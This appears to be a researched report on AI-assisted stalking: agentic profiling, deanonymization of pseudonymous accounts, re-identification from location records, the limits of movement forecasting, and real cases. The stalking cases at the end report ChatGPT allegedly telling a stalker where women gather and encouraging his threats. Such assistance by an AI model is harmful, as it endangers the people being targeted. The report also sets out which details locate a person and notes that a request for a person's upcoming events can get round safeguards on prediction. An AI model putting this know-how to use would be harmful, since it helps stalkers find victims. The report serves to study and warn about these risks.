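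The researchers first tried it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and checked every fact by hand. They then ran it on 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked the facts about themselves. The table gives averages per person.

| Who was profiled | Who or what searched | Facts found | Facts correct | Time | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 min | 3.3% |
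| Computer scientists | IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 min | 30.0% |
| Computer scientists | IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 min | 3.3% |
| Computer scientists | Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 min | – |
| Volunteers | IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 67.8 | 92.3% | 6 min | 0% |

Chen and colleagues summarize this as over 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3 a person, but those figures come from different runs. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. The runs that were both accurate and fast used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for which they give no price. Even at 21 minutes, under $3 a person is cheap.

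Oddly, GPT-4.1 did much better with the volunteers than with the scientists, perhaps because the volunteers were easier to profile or because people are more lenient than researchers when they check facts about themselves. The accuracy figure counts every fact equally, whether it is a conference paper or a home address, and the most common facts were about people's achievements and online accounts. Academics also have unusually full public records, and the researchers acknowledge that their results are probably near the upper limit of what an agent can find.

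One volunteer's case, though only a single example, is much closer to the danger that Nora faces. Starting from a name, the agent found the volunteer's homepage, which linked to a social media account about their hobbies. Posts from cafés clustered around a workplace in one city, and weekend posts came regularly from another. No post stated the volunteer's weekly commute or the location of the family home, but the agent worked out both from this pattern. It also estimated the volunteer's wealth from the restaurants they visited. The volunteer was deeply shocked and confirmed that all of it was right.

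### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

IcebergExplorer needs a name to start from. Many people post under a pseudonym, partly to keep those posts separate from the rest of their lives. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could connect such posts to a real person.

Researchers tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles. They removed names, links and usernames, then gave the agent web search and a summary of what was left. It correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

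Lermen and colleagues say that accounts linked to LinkedIn pages were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. Their owners were not trying to hide, and had probably written more freely about their jobs than someone who was. The identification rate was lower for partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists talked about using AI. Of 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent appeared to name nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves, so even the nine are uncertain.

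A stalker may instead know who the target is and want to find the account she now uses under another name. The researchers built a system for this kind of matching. A model summarizes each account, and the system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together for similar people. Other models then compare the closest candidates and rate their confidence in the best match. The researchers searched for 987 people from LinkedIn among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, which compared fixed attributes such as cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

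Everyone in that test had an account to find, which a real requester could not count on. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision, the share of matches that are right:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\, T}{\pi\, T + \pi\, M + (1-\pi)\, F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of targets who have an account in the pool. The system matches a share $T$ of these targets correctly and a share $M$ to the wrong account. It also matches a share $F$ of the targets who have no account in the pool to someone else's account.

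Suppose a system finds the right account for 50% of the targets who have one, and matches 1% of targets to a wrong account whether or not they have one. If every target has an account, 98% of the matches are right. If one target in a hundred does, only 33% are right, and the rest point to strangers. To reduce these errors, a requester can demand more confidence and accept fewer matches. In a test on Reddit, researchers estimated that a system could find about 9% of the people who had an account, with 90% of its matches right, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

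Starting a new account may not help much either. The researchers split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them, as if each person had abandoned one account and opened another. Their best system correctly matched the two parts for about a third of the users, at 99% precision. That system has to rank thousands of matches against each other, so it would suit a company or a government better than a stalker with one target. Both parts also came from the same account, and someone hiding might write differently under a new name.

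People who post more are much easier to match. When the researchers compared Reddit users only by the movies they discussed, they found, at 90% precision, 3.1% of users who mentioned one movie in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

### Why home and work identify people

A movement record may contain only times and coordinates. Data brokers collect such records from phones and sell them without names. In 2019, journalists examined one broker's dataset, which held more than 50 billion location readings from 12 million American phones.

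Location records remain distinctive after the names are removed. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes a 2013 study by de Montjoye and colleagues of the phone records of 1.5 million people. For 95% of them, four points, each a place and a time, were enough to distinguish their records from everyone else's in the data.

The four points can single out a record without naming its owner. To know which record is Nora's, a requester must already know four places she has been and when. He could learn this from her posts if she has shared four dated photos from identifiable places. With the right dataset, he could then pick out her record and read everything else in it, including the places she never posted about.

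One might expect people to blend in as the dataset grows, but this happens slowly. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, studied the share of people whom a given number of points singles out, which they call unicity. Unicity falls as the number of people $N$ rises, but by less and less, so the curve always stays above a straight line that touches it at any size $N_0$:

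$$\epsilon(N) \ge \epsilon(N_0) + (N-N_0)\,\epsilon'(N_0)$$

They measured the curve up to one million people and extrapolated it to 20 million. At that size, four points would still single out at least 73% of people, and five points at least 90%.

The most useful points are a person's home and work anchors, the two places where a movement record clusters most. They are easy to find because most people spend their nights at one and their weekdays at the other, and few people share both. Suppose 3,000 people live in the streets around Nora's church, and one in every thousand people in the city works within a block or two of her clinic. If home and work were unrelated, only about three of her neighbors would work there. The real number might be higher, since people often take jobs near home. The Register (2009) reported a similar finding by two researchers, Golle and Partridge, that even coarse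 home and work locations are often enough to single a person out.

Unlike four arbitrary points, these two places can also lead to a name, because directories list who lives at an address and many employers list their staff online. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a 2015 review, describes an estimate that someone with home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a phone network's users from the two towers each user connected to most. The review also makes the common mistake of describing the 95% result as a rate of identifying people.

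### From coordinates to a name

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried to identify 172 drivers by name, using at least two weeks of GPS records for each. He used four simple methods to estimate where each driver lived, then looked up the results in a free online directory. This gave the right name for about 5% of the drivers, or roughly nine people. He found the home addresses of a larger share.

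According to Thees and colleagues, two technical problems limited Krumm's results. The software that turned coordinates into addresses was poor, and only 1.2% of the location readings gave the driver's true home address. The directory had no listing for 43% of the addresses that drivers had reported. An agent can partly overcome both problems by comparing several possible addresses and searching for a name in many more places.

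Thees and colleagues built such a system with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, and tested it on 43 people in Switzerland who had consented. The system finds the home and work anchors, converts them to addresses, and checks what kind of building the home is. A house with one household can lead to a single name, while a large apartment block may end the search. If the search continues, the system looks for people linked to both places and seeks independent confirmation before naming anyone. It stops at any stage where the evidence is too weak.

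The researchers also searched the web by hand to decide which participants could be named from public sources. The table compares their conclusions with the system's.

| What public sources allowed | System named a person | System found only a household | System gave no result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Finding only the household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
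| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The system correctly named 18 of the 43 participants (42%), or 18 of the 25 who could be named from public sources (72%). It gave one wrong name. It gave no result for five people it could have named, but for two of them it had found the right name and rated the evidence too weak. In both cases where it identified only a household, the household was correct, so a requester would have learned the person's last name.

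An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without human help. The researchers finished all 43 attempts in a day for about $96 in total, or a little over $5 per correct name. They did not time a human analyst on the same task, so the saving is hard to estimate.

The fairer comparison with Krumm's 5% is 42%, not the 72% that Thees and colleagues use, because Krumm's figure covers all his drivers. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the progress. Krumm used real GPS records, which can be noisier than simulated ones. Thees and colleagues simulated three weeks of movements around each participant's true home and work addresses, which made it likely that the densest clusters would be in the right places.

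In another respect, the simulation made the task harder, because the participants' leisure stops were random places near their homes and workplaces, added as distractions. Nora's real record would show her at the running track on Tuesday evenings, and a requester could compare that with the club's published results. This might be enough to identify her even if she lived in a large apartment block.

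The 43 participants were also a convenience sample, people the researchers could easily recruit. About half lived in single-household buildings, 19 were in a public residential register, and 33 appeared by name on a company website. People in the register were easier to name, so the success rate would probably be lower in a country without such listings. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 28% to 57%, even if the researchers had chosen the participants at random. The study shows that an agent can cheaply name some people, but not how many of the millions in a broker's dataset it could name.

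Naming the person behind a location record causes harm beyond revealing who they are, because the name applies to every point in the record. Thees and colleagues give the example of a local politician whose record shows weekly visits to an ice rink, a child's football practice on Friday afternoons and a regular restaurant table on Monday evenings. Anyone who links the politician's name to that record learns all of these habits, with their days and times.

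## How well future whereabouts can be forecast

A requester who knows someone's name and weekly routine still has to work out where that person will be at a particular time. When researchers test real forecasts of the next place someone will visit, even good methods are usually right less than half the time. The most quoted figure, 93%, makes forecasting sound almost solved, but it comes from a 2010 study of phone records that measured something different from what a stalker wants to know. Still, a stalker doesn't need to know where someone will be all week, and even a person with an irregular life can be very predictable for one or two hours of it.

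### Where the 93% comes from

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) examines how accurate the best possible forecast could be, without trying to build it. The researchers had three months of billing records from 45,000 mobile phone users, showing the nearest tower each time someone used their phone. Each tower covered about three square kilometers on average. They turned each person's records into an hourly sequence of towers.

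They then estimated the entropy of each sequence, which measures in bits how uncertain the next hour's tower is to someone who knows all the earlier ones. A person who picked at random among 64 towers would have an entropy of 6 bits, because $2^6 = 64$. The typical user had an entropy of about 0.8 bits, which is like picking at random among $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$ towers. It is this low because people return to the same few places in much the same order.

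A result from information theory called Fano's inequality converts this entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. For a person with entropy $S$ who moves among $N$ places, the ceiling $P$ is the solution of

$$S = H(P) + (1-P)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$. The term $H(P)$ is the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right. The other term covers the cases where it is wrong, when the person could be in any of the remaining $N-1$ places.

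For someone with an entropy of 0.8 bits who visits 50 places, $\log_2 49 \approx 5.61$. The right-hand side is $0.384 + 0.075 \times 5.61 \approx 0.805$ at $P = 0.925$ and 0.796 at $P = 0.926$. It equals 0.8 between the two, so the ceiling is just over 92.5%. Song and colleagues found that almost everyone's ceiling was close to 93%, including people who regularly traveled hundreds of kilometers.

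The study's average figure of 93% is an upper limit on how accurately people's locations could be predicted, not an accuracy the researchers achieved. KDnuggets' *Study Makes It Official* (2010) confused the two when it said that Albert-László Barabási, one of the researchers, could predict readers' locations at any time with 93% accuracy on average. The closest thing in the study to a working forecast is a measure of regularity, the share of the time that people were at their most usual tower for that hour of the week. It averaged about 70%, rising to about 90% at night and falling to its lowest between noon and 1 p.m. and between 6 and 7 p.m.

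The 70% figure is more relevant to stalking than the 93% ceiling. A stalker who knows where someone usually is on Tuesdays at seven could plan a week ahead, whereas the ceiling applies to a forecaster who knows where the person was up to an hour ago. The 70% is also slightly too high, because the same records were used to identify each person's usual tower and to test the prediction.

### Why the ceiling is so high

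About 70% of the hours in a typical user's records had no location, because the phone company learned where people were only when they used their phones. Song and colleagues estimated what the entropy would have been with complete records, and checked the method on 100 users whose location they had for every hour. They also left out people who used their phones less than once every two hours on average, so the 93% applies to fairly heavy phone users.

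A bigger problem is that people mostly stay where they are. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) repeated the calculation with phone location data from 604 people in a study of Copenhagen students. At about the same resolution as the 2010 study, the ceiling was 95.5%, but guessing that people would stay put for the next hour was right 88.3% of the time. Shorter intervals and larger areas raise the ceiling toward 100%, since hardly anyone leaves a large area within a few minutes.

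A stalker who knows that a woman is at home gains little from learning that she will probably still be there in an hour, but more from learning where she will go next. To measure how predictable the next place is, Ikanovic and Mollgaard removed the repeats from each sequence, so that "home, home, home, office" became "home, office". They found that the next place could be predicted correctly at most 71.1% of the time. A simple Markov model, which guesses the place that has most often followed the current one, was right 39.8% of the time in their tests.

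*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) reported similar results from 454 students. The table compares the ceilings with what simple methods achieved.

| Study | What the forecaster has to name | Ceiling | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Phone tower in the next hour | 93% | 70% (usual tower for that hour of the week) |
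| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | 1.7 km square in the next hour | 95.5% | 88.3% (stays put) |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Next place visited | 71.1% | 39.8% (Markov model) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | 50 m square in the next 15 minutes | about 95% | about 70% (stays put) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | Next place visited | about 68% | about 40% (Markov model) |

The two 2016 papers used data from the same Copenhagen project, so their agreement doesn't establish that predictions of a person's next place can be at most about 70% accurate for people in general. The project's participants were students, who may well have less regular lives than office workers.

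Cuttone and colleagues also found that the next place is hard to guess partly because 20% to 25% of the students' moves were to places they had never been. About 70% of all the places the students visited appeared in their records only once. A forecaster who has only a list of past visits can't name a place that isn't on it. Another team, cited in the same paper, revised the ceiling for the original question to between 81% and 85% by excluding places too far away for the person to reach in time.

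Other critics think the usual calculation can set the ceiling too low. Song and colleagues estimated entropy with a file-compression technique, which works because repetitive sequences compress well. According to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018), the technique tends to overstate the entropy of short sequences, which lowers the ceiling. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the calculation misses patterns that span long periods, so the ceiling applies to Markov models but not to every possible forecaster. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) adds that researchers have used inconsistent logarithms in the formula, so ceilings from different papers may not be comparable.

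*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a ceiling mainly helps researchers decide whether a better algorithm is worth the effort. It is less useful for judging the danger to a particular person, because it is an average over every hour and applies only to a forecaster who has nothing but the person's past locations.

### Guessing the next place from check-ins

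Strangers rarely have anyone's phone records. They are more likely to see check-ins, which are posts in which people name the place they are at. Next-place prediction, which means forecasting someone's next location from their earlier ones, is much harder with check-ins. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) calculated the same kind of ceiling for users of Gowalla, a former check-in app. The most common value was about 40%, but the ceiling varied widely between users, 23 of whom never checked in at the same place twice.

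*Guess Where You Go* (Zhai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best published results for language models. A model trained on check-ins predicted each user's next one, and its first guess was right 40.3% of the time in New York, 33.1% in Tokyo and 27.2% in California. A method from 2015 scored between 5% and 12% on the same data. The California data came from Gowalla, so if the 40% ceiling is roughly right, there may be little room for improvement.

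These users were easier to forecast than most people would be. The researchers removed everyone with fewer than ten check-ins and every place with fewer than ten, which would exclude most friends' apartments. The remaining New Yorkers had an average of 136 check-ins each. The model also had to predict only the place of someone's next check-in, and people don't check in everywhere they go.

The research has an ordinary commercial purpose. Zhai and colleagues work for Amap, a Chinese map service that uses a small version of the model to suggest a destination when people open the app.

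Some published results are too inconsistent to rely on. *Can We Predict Your Next Move Without Breaking Your Privacy?* (Soni, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) gives two different ranges for how often a language-model method's first guess was right on the same four sets of check-ins. The abstract puts the figure at about 9% to 13%, but the results table gives 12% to 52%. People who say that language models are bad at this task often have the lower range in mind, but it is weak evidence for that view.

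### What a general-purpose model can do

A requester is more likely to use a chatbot than to train a model on a city's check-ins. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on real phone records from Shenzhen, China. For each of 1,000 residents, the model received up to six days of movements and predicted where the person would go next after 2 p.m. on a Monday. It chose between the correct place and 99 others near the person's current location.

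GPT-5.5 chose correctly 5.6% of the time with no data from earlier days and 18.5% of the time with six days of data. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The model correctly predicted 33.1% of trips to places the person had already visited, but only 0.4% of trips to new ones. A simple rule based on how often and how recently the person had visited each place was right 33.0% of the time overall, better than the model, and could be run in a spreadsheet.

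GPT-5.5's score depended heavily on which wrong answers were listed. For 300 of the same people, Wang and colleagues replaced the nearby places with popular ones from across the city, and the model's score rose from 21.7% to 64.3%, well above the simple rule's 43.8%. In the original lists, the model tended to prefer nearby places, but the right answer was usually the farthest one, and always picking the farthest would have been right 61.6% of the time. Neither score measures how well the model would do in real life, where nobody supplies a list of 100 places that is certain to include the right one.

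The researchers also gave the model each person's age, gender, occupation and income, which made no detectable difference to its accuracy. This suggests a stalker would learn more from a few days of someone's movements than from a detailed description of who they are. But the model never saw anyone's home or work address, which would probably be more useful than their age or income.

Another reason not to apply these results to weekly habits is that the records ran from a Tuesday to the following Monday, so the model had no data from an earlier Monday. The records could not have shown, for example, that someone went swimming every Monday at three.

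### Routines that a model has memorized

Models trained on movement records can also reveal where people in the training data went. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) trained several models to predict people's next locations, using phone data from two Chinese cities and one Japanese city. The best accuracy ranged from 22.5% in the Japanese data to 92.7% in Shenzhen. The high score is probably largely due to people staying put, since the models predicted locations only half an hour ahead. The researchers had also filled gaps in the data at night and during working hours with each person's presumed home and workplace.

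One test for memorization compared the probability a model assigned to a real three-day record from its training data with the probabilities it assigned to similar records from other people that were not in that data. If the model had learned only general patterns, these probabilities should be about equal, and the training record would rank in the top tenth about 10% of the time. With one standard neural network, 88.9% of the Japanese training records ranked that high, as did 67% of those from Shenzhen and 21.8% of those from Shanghai.

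Kouam and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew the first 6 to 24 hours of a record and used the model to reconstruct the rest. Reconstruction tended to take fewer attempts when the model had memorized the record more strongly. In another test, the attacker knew someone's home and tried to find their workplace. Memorization helped there too, although the effect was weaker in some datasets.

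In the Shenzhen data, people with regular movements were the most exposed, and they are also the easiest to forecast. But each model was trained on only 2,000 records, which may have made memorization more likely than in a large commercial system. The researchers did not test general-purpose language models, so the results don't show that a chatbot has memorized anyone's commute.

### Forecasting from posts alone

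The work closest to a stalker's situation is older and doesn't involve a language model. Pellet, Shiaeles and Stavrou (2019), in *Localising social network users and profiling their movement*, collected Twitter, Facebook and Instagram posts, first from their own friends and then from friends of friends who agreed to take part. Their software looked for location tags and place names in the posts, and could also infer a person's location from their friends' locations. It then used how often each person had visited each place, and the usual time between visits, to estimate where they would be.

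Pellet and colleagues report that the system was right 77.72% of the time, judged against users' own reports of where they were. That is higher than the results from check-ins, but the paper doesn't state how exact a "place" had to be. If naming the right city was enough, guessing everyone's home city might have done just as well. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to where people were at the time or where they went later.

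The data was also sparse, with 5,447 location records for more than 6,500 users, or fewer than one per person. Only 19 were exact coordinates or check-ins. About two thirds were place names that software had picked out of the text, and someone who mentions Paris in a post may not be there.

None of these studies tests the whole chain with a current model. Such a test would involve giving a model the public posts of consenting participants, asking it where they would be at a given time, and checking whether they were there. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on language models and movement, including next-place prediction, invented travel diaries and questions about movement records. It doesn't describe such a test, though finding one was not the review's purpose. The danger from forecasts based on public posts is therefore an inference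 from separate results about finding places, building profiles and predicting movements.

### Why one predictable hour is enough

Low average accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers score a forecaster on every move a person makes, while a stalker can choose the hour. Emil Roth, an invented man, takes a pottery class on Tuesday evenings. Suppose that a requester knows about ten of the classes, and Emil was at nine of them. A standard way to estimate the chance that he will come next time is Laplace's rule of succession. For someone who came $k$ times out of $n$, it gives

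$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{9+1}{10+2} \approx 0.83$$

The rule starts by assuming that every attendance rate is equally likely. This keeps the estimate a little below the raw 90%, which is sensible after only ten classes. The uncertainty is still large. On the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that Emil's true attendance rate is between 64% and 97%.

A stalker who misses Emil once can also come back. The chance that Emil misses the next class is 2/12. If he does, he will have attended nine of eleven classes, and under the rule his chance of missing the following one is 3/13. The chance that he misses both is about 4%, so a stalker who waits outside on two Tuesdays has about a 96% chance of meeting him, provided his habits don't change.

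Suppose the requester can predict only this class. The students in Cuttone and colleagues' data made about 20 stops a week. If Emil does the same, and the requester gets every other stop wrong, the forecasts will be right about 4% of the time ($0.83/20$). That would be a very low score in a next-place test, worse than GPT-5.5's in Shenzhen without any earlier days to go on, but it would be enough to find Emil at the class.

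A stalker could wait on any working day for someone who has a fixed commute. In the 2010 phone records, people were least predictable at lunchtime and in the early evening, when many of them were traveling. But that average includes both people who leave work at a different time every day and people who always catch the same train.

### Why posts exaggerate a routine

The calculation for Emil is only as accurate as the count of nine out of ten. If that count comes from his posts, it is probably too high, because people tend to post about the classes they attend and not the ones they miss.

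Suppose Emil went to 18 of 30 weekly classes, or 60%. He posted photos from nine of the classes he attended. On the 12 Tuesdays he missed, he posted only one photo showing he was elsewhere, at a restaurant. The requester therefore has evidence about ten Tuesdays, nine with Emil in class and one without. From these, Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance that he will attend the next class, about 23 percentage points above his true rate.

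Treating the 20 silent weeks as absences would be just as misleading, since it would put his attendance at 30%. The posts show only that Emil went to between 9 and 29 of the 30 classes. A forecast that ignores this range will sound much more certain than it should.

A complete record doesn't have this problem. Nora's running club publishes the results of every time trial, so a week without her name means she didn't finish that evening's race. Nine out of eleven is her actual attendance rate, and the estimate from Laplace's rule, 10/13 or 77%, is more trustworthy than the higher one for Emil. Results pages, team sheets and attendance lists can therefore reveal more than a person's own posts.

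Old location data can mislead a forecaster when a person's routine changes. Cuttone and colleagues show the weekly schedule of one student whose home changed in week 20, along with much of the student's routine. A forecaster who averaged over the whole record would have kept predicting that the student would be at the old address for some time after the move.

### Announced plans

People sometimes announce where they will be, and a model can then answer without forecasting. Suppose Emil posts that he will have a stall at a craft fair in another town on Saturday from ten o'clock. He has never been to that town, so a method that relies on his past movements would almost certainly fail to predict the visit, while a model that finds the post only has to repeat it.

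The limits on predictability don't apply here, because they cover only forecasts made from past locations alone. This forecast could also go wrong in different ways. The post might be about last year's fair or a different Emil Roth, or he might cancel. A newer post might prevent these errors, but a longer record of his movements would do little to help.

Other people often announce where someone will be. A conference program lists its speakers, a sports club publishes its fixtures, and a friend may mention a birthday dinner. The person may never have posted anything and may have no way to take the information down. Safeguards that cover only prediction may miss these announcements. A model that refuses to predict where someone will be might still agree to summarize their upcoming events, which would be just as useful to a stalker.

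Many realistic cases combine a known plan with a pattern in the person's past behavior. The club's timetable gives the exact place and time of Nora's time trial, so the requester needs her past results only to judge whether she will come. That is far easier than picking her next stop from all the places in a city, which is the task in studies of next-place prediction.

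## How location knowledge has been used to stalk and attack people

People used openly available information to find and attack others long before AI models could help them. In the best-documented cases, the attackers did very little forecasting. They got an address, or identified a place the victim regularly passed, and chose a time when someone was likely to be there. In several newer cases, people used AI models, mostly to confide in, to help with writing or to make fake images. Prosecutors did not allege in any of the prosecutions described below that a model worked out where the victim was, and no such prosecution seems to have become public by late 2026.

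### Attacks without AI

In October 1999, Liam Youens shot and killed Amy Boyer as she left work in New Hampshire. He had been obsessed with her since they were in high school together, according to *The Amy Boyer Case*, by the American privacy group EPIC. To find her, he used Docusearch, a company that sold personal information over the internet.

The New Hampshire Supreme Court described his orders in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc* (2003). On July 29 he gave the company his own name, address and phone number and paid $20 for Boyer's date of birth. He later bought her Social Security number for $45. Docusearch failed to find her workplace at first and refunded his $109, but by then he had paid for a second attempt. He received her home address on September 7, for $30, and her work address the next day. He had both addresses within six weeks of his first order, and these searches cost him $204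 after the refund.

Youens needed to know where Boyer would be at a particular time, and her work address gave him most of that, since people usually leave work at about the same time each day. A Docusearch subcontractor had obtained the address by phoning Boyer under a pretext. She might have noticed from the call that someone was looking for her, but she would have had no such warning if a model had found the address on her employer's staff page.

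Boyer's mother sued Docusearch. According to LexPlug's *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc*, the court held that an information broker owes reasonable care to the people whose details it sells because criminal misuse such as stalking is foreseeable, especially when the broker doesn't know the client or why the client wants the information. The court also said that a work address is not private if the public can readily see where the person works. The broker's duty of care therefore did not depend on whether the information was secret.

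In 2019, a man attacked a pop singer outside her home in Tokyo. According to the BBC and the Japanese broadcaster NHK, he told police that he had enlarged a selfie she posted and seen a train station reflected in her eyes. He identified the station from street-level images online, waited there, and followed her home. He had also studied videos she filmed in her apartment to work out where in the building she lived.

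He learned from the photo only which station she used, and he found her address by waiting for her and following her. A model that named the neighborhood in a photo but withheld the street would have given him nearly as much as he needed. He identified the station by eye, something the AI models in Luo and colleagues' tests could rarely do.

In July 2020, a lawyer who had once argued a case before the federal judge Esther Salas went to her New Jersey home dressed as a delivery driver. He shot and killed her son and wounded her husband. Salas was in another part of the house and was not hurt. She later said publicly that he had compiled a dossier on her family and knew where they lived and which church they attended.

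The home address was the crucial fact. The attacker did not reach the person he was apparently looking for, but he shot the people who were there. The likelihood that a target is at home therefore understates the danger of giving out her address. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that an agent could now assemble a similar dossier in minutes, but it is hard to say whether that would have mattered to a man who was willing to do the research himself.

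Federal prosecutors say that in June 2025, well after chatbots had become common, Vance Boelter disguised himself as a police officer and drove to the homes of four Minnesota state legislators in one night. He is accused of killing Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House, and her husband, and of wounding a state senator and his wife. The FBI's affidavit describes notebooks with the names of dozens of officials and a list of websites that sell or publish people's addresses. It attributes his research to such sites, not to a chatbot.

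For this plan, knowing a legislator's address was almost as useful as a prediction of where they would be, because most people are at home in the middle of the night. Song and colleagues also found phone users easiest to place at that time. One of the four legislators was away, but this meant only a short detour for the attacker because he had other addresses.

Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that data brokers that sell people's addresses have helped violent people find their victims for decades, and that people who want to attack public officials now increasingly use them too. The service has also become much cheaper since Youens paid $204. Some sites sell a file with a person's home address for as little as $0.95, according to Komando (2026) in *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met*.

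Komando describes two arrests in August 2026 of men accused of stalking women they had first seen on social media. In the Illinois case, police said the man "researched them and found their address". Police caught him near the woman's home at about 2:39 a.m. Neither account mentions AI. Two arrests are weak evidence for the trend Komando claims, and the article's sponsor sells a service that removes people's details from websites.

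### Requests to the makers of GeoSpy

The earliest clear evidence that people wanted to use AI to locate people to stalk concerns GeoSpy, a program built by the Boston company Graylark Technologies to work out where photos were taken. In January 2025, *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*, from the technology news site 404 Media, reported that members of the public had been using GeoSpy for months and that some had asked for help stalking specific women. The founder pushed back hard against these requests, and the company closed the program to the public after 404 Media contacted him. By then it was marketing GeoSpy to police and government agencies.

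The photos these users had might have led them to a woman's street, or only to a hotel she visited once. The requests show that some people wanted to use the tool for stalking, but not that any of them found a woman by using it.

The requests came to light because users made them to company staff, who could object. A user who uploads a photo to a general chatbot and asks only where it was taken doesn't have to tell anyone why. Closing GeoSpy to the public also restricted access to this ability only briefly, because OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could then try much the same thing.

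### The Zhou case

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT where his former girlfriend usually went and how he planned to kill her. She had ended their six-month relationship in March 2026, by phone because she feared his reaction. He began by writing about the breakup, her interests, the places she often visited and his jealousy of other men, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting.

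The messages became violent over about two months. *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (爱范儿, 2026), which draws on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant, describes his plan to wait for her with flowers in her gym's parking lot and, if she refused to take him back, to shoot her and then himself. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that he also named weapons he claimed to have bought and gave details about tracking her schedule and location in the messages. His lawyer later said he had not owned any guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

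OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, and its staff reviewed them. The company then made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed the messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office about six days before Zhou's arrest on May 29. Detectives compared them with harassing messages the woman had saved and concluded the threat was credible. An officer who read the log thought it showed repeated rehearsal and planning, not just vague venting.

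On August 13, Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and sentenced him to eight years of probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor.

Zhou's plan depended on knowing when his former girlfriend would be in the gym parking lot. He seems to have known her habits from the relationship, and nothing in these reports indicates that ChatGPT found the gym or predicted when she would go. Colton's phrase "tracking her schedule and location" could mean that Zhou asked ChatGPT for help or that he described what he was already doing. The log that police received contained only Zhou's messages, according to IT之家, so nobody can tell from it whether ChatGPT encouraged him, tried to calm him down or refused to continue.

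It is easier to argue that AI made a difference to Zhou's arrest. The woman knew he was harassing her, since he kept contacting her from new numbers after she blocked him. But he had told ChatGPT that she did not know about his threats to kill her, and OpenAI reported this to the police. Youens had also written about his intentions, on a website that discussed stalking and killing Boyer, as VanHofwegen notes in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc*, but nobody acted on it in time.

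Nobody knows whether Zhou would have carried out the plan. It's also unclear how often this kind of screening would catch a stalker, because Zhou stated his intentions outright and repeatedly. A stalker who asked only when the gym's evening classes finished would give a reviewer little reason to suspect him.

### Other cases involving chatbots

Brett Dadig, a Pennsylvania man, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. According to the Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), he harassed 11 women, turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, and followed some of them from work. The department also says he relied on a chatbot's advice while stalking them.

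Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports that Dadig asked ChatGPT where his future wife was. By his own account, it suggested the kinds of places where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. It also allegedly encouraged him to continue the podcast on which he threatened women.

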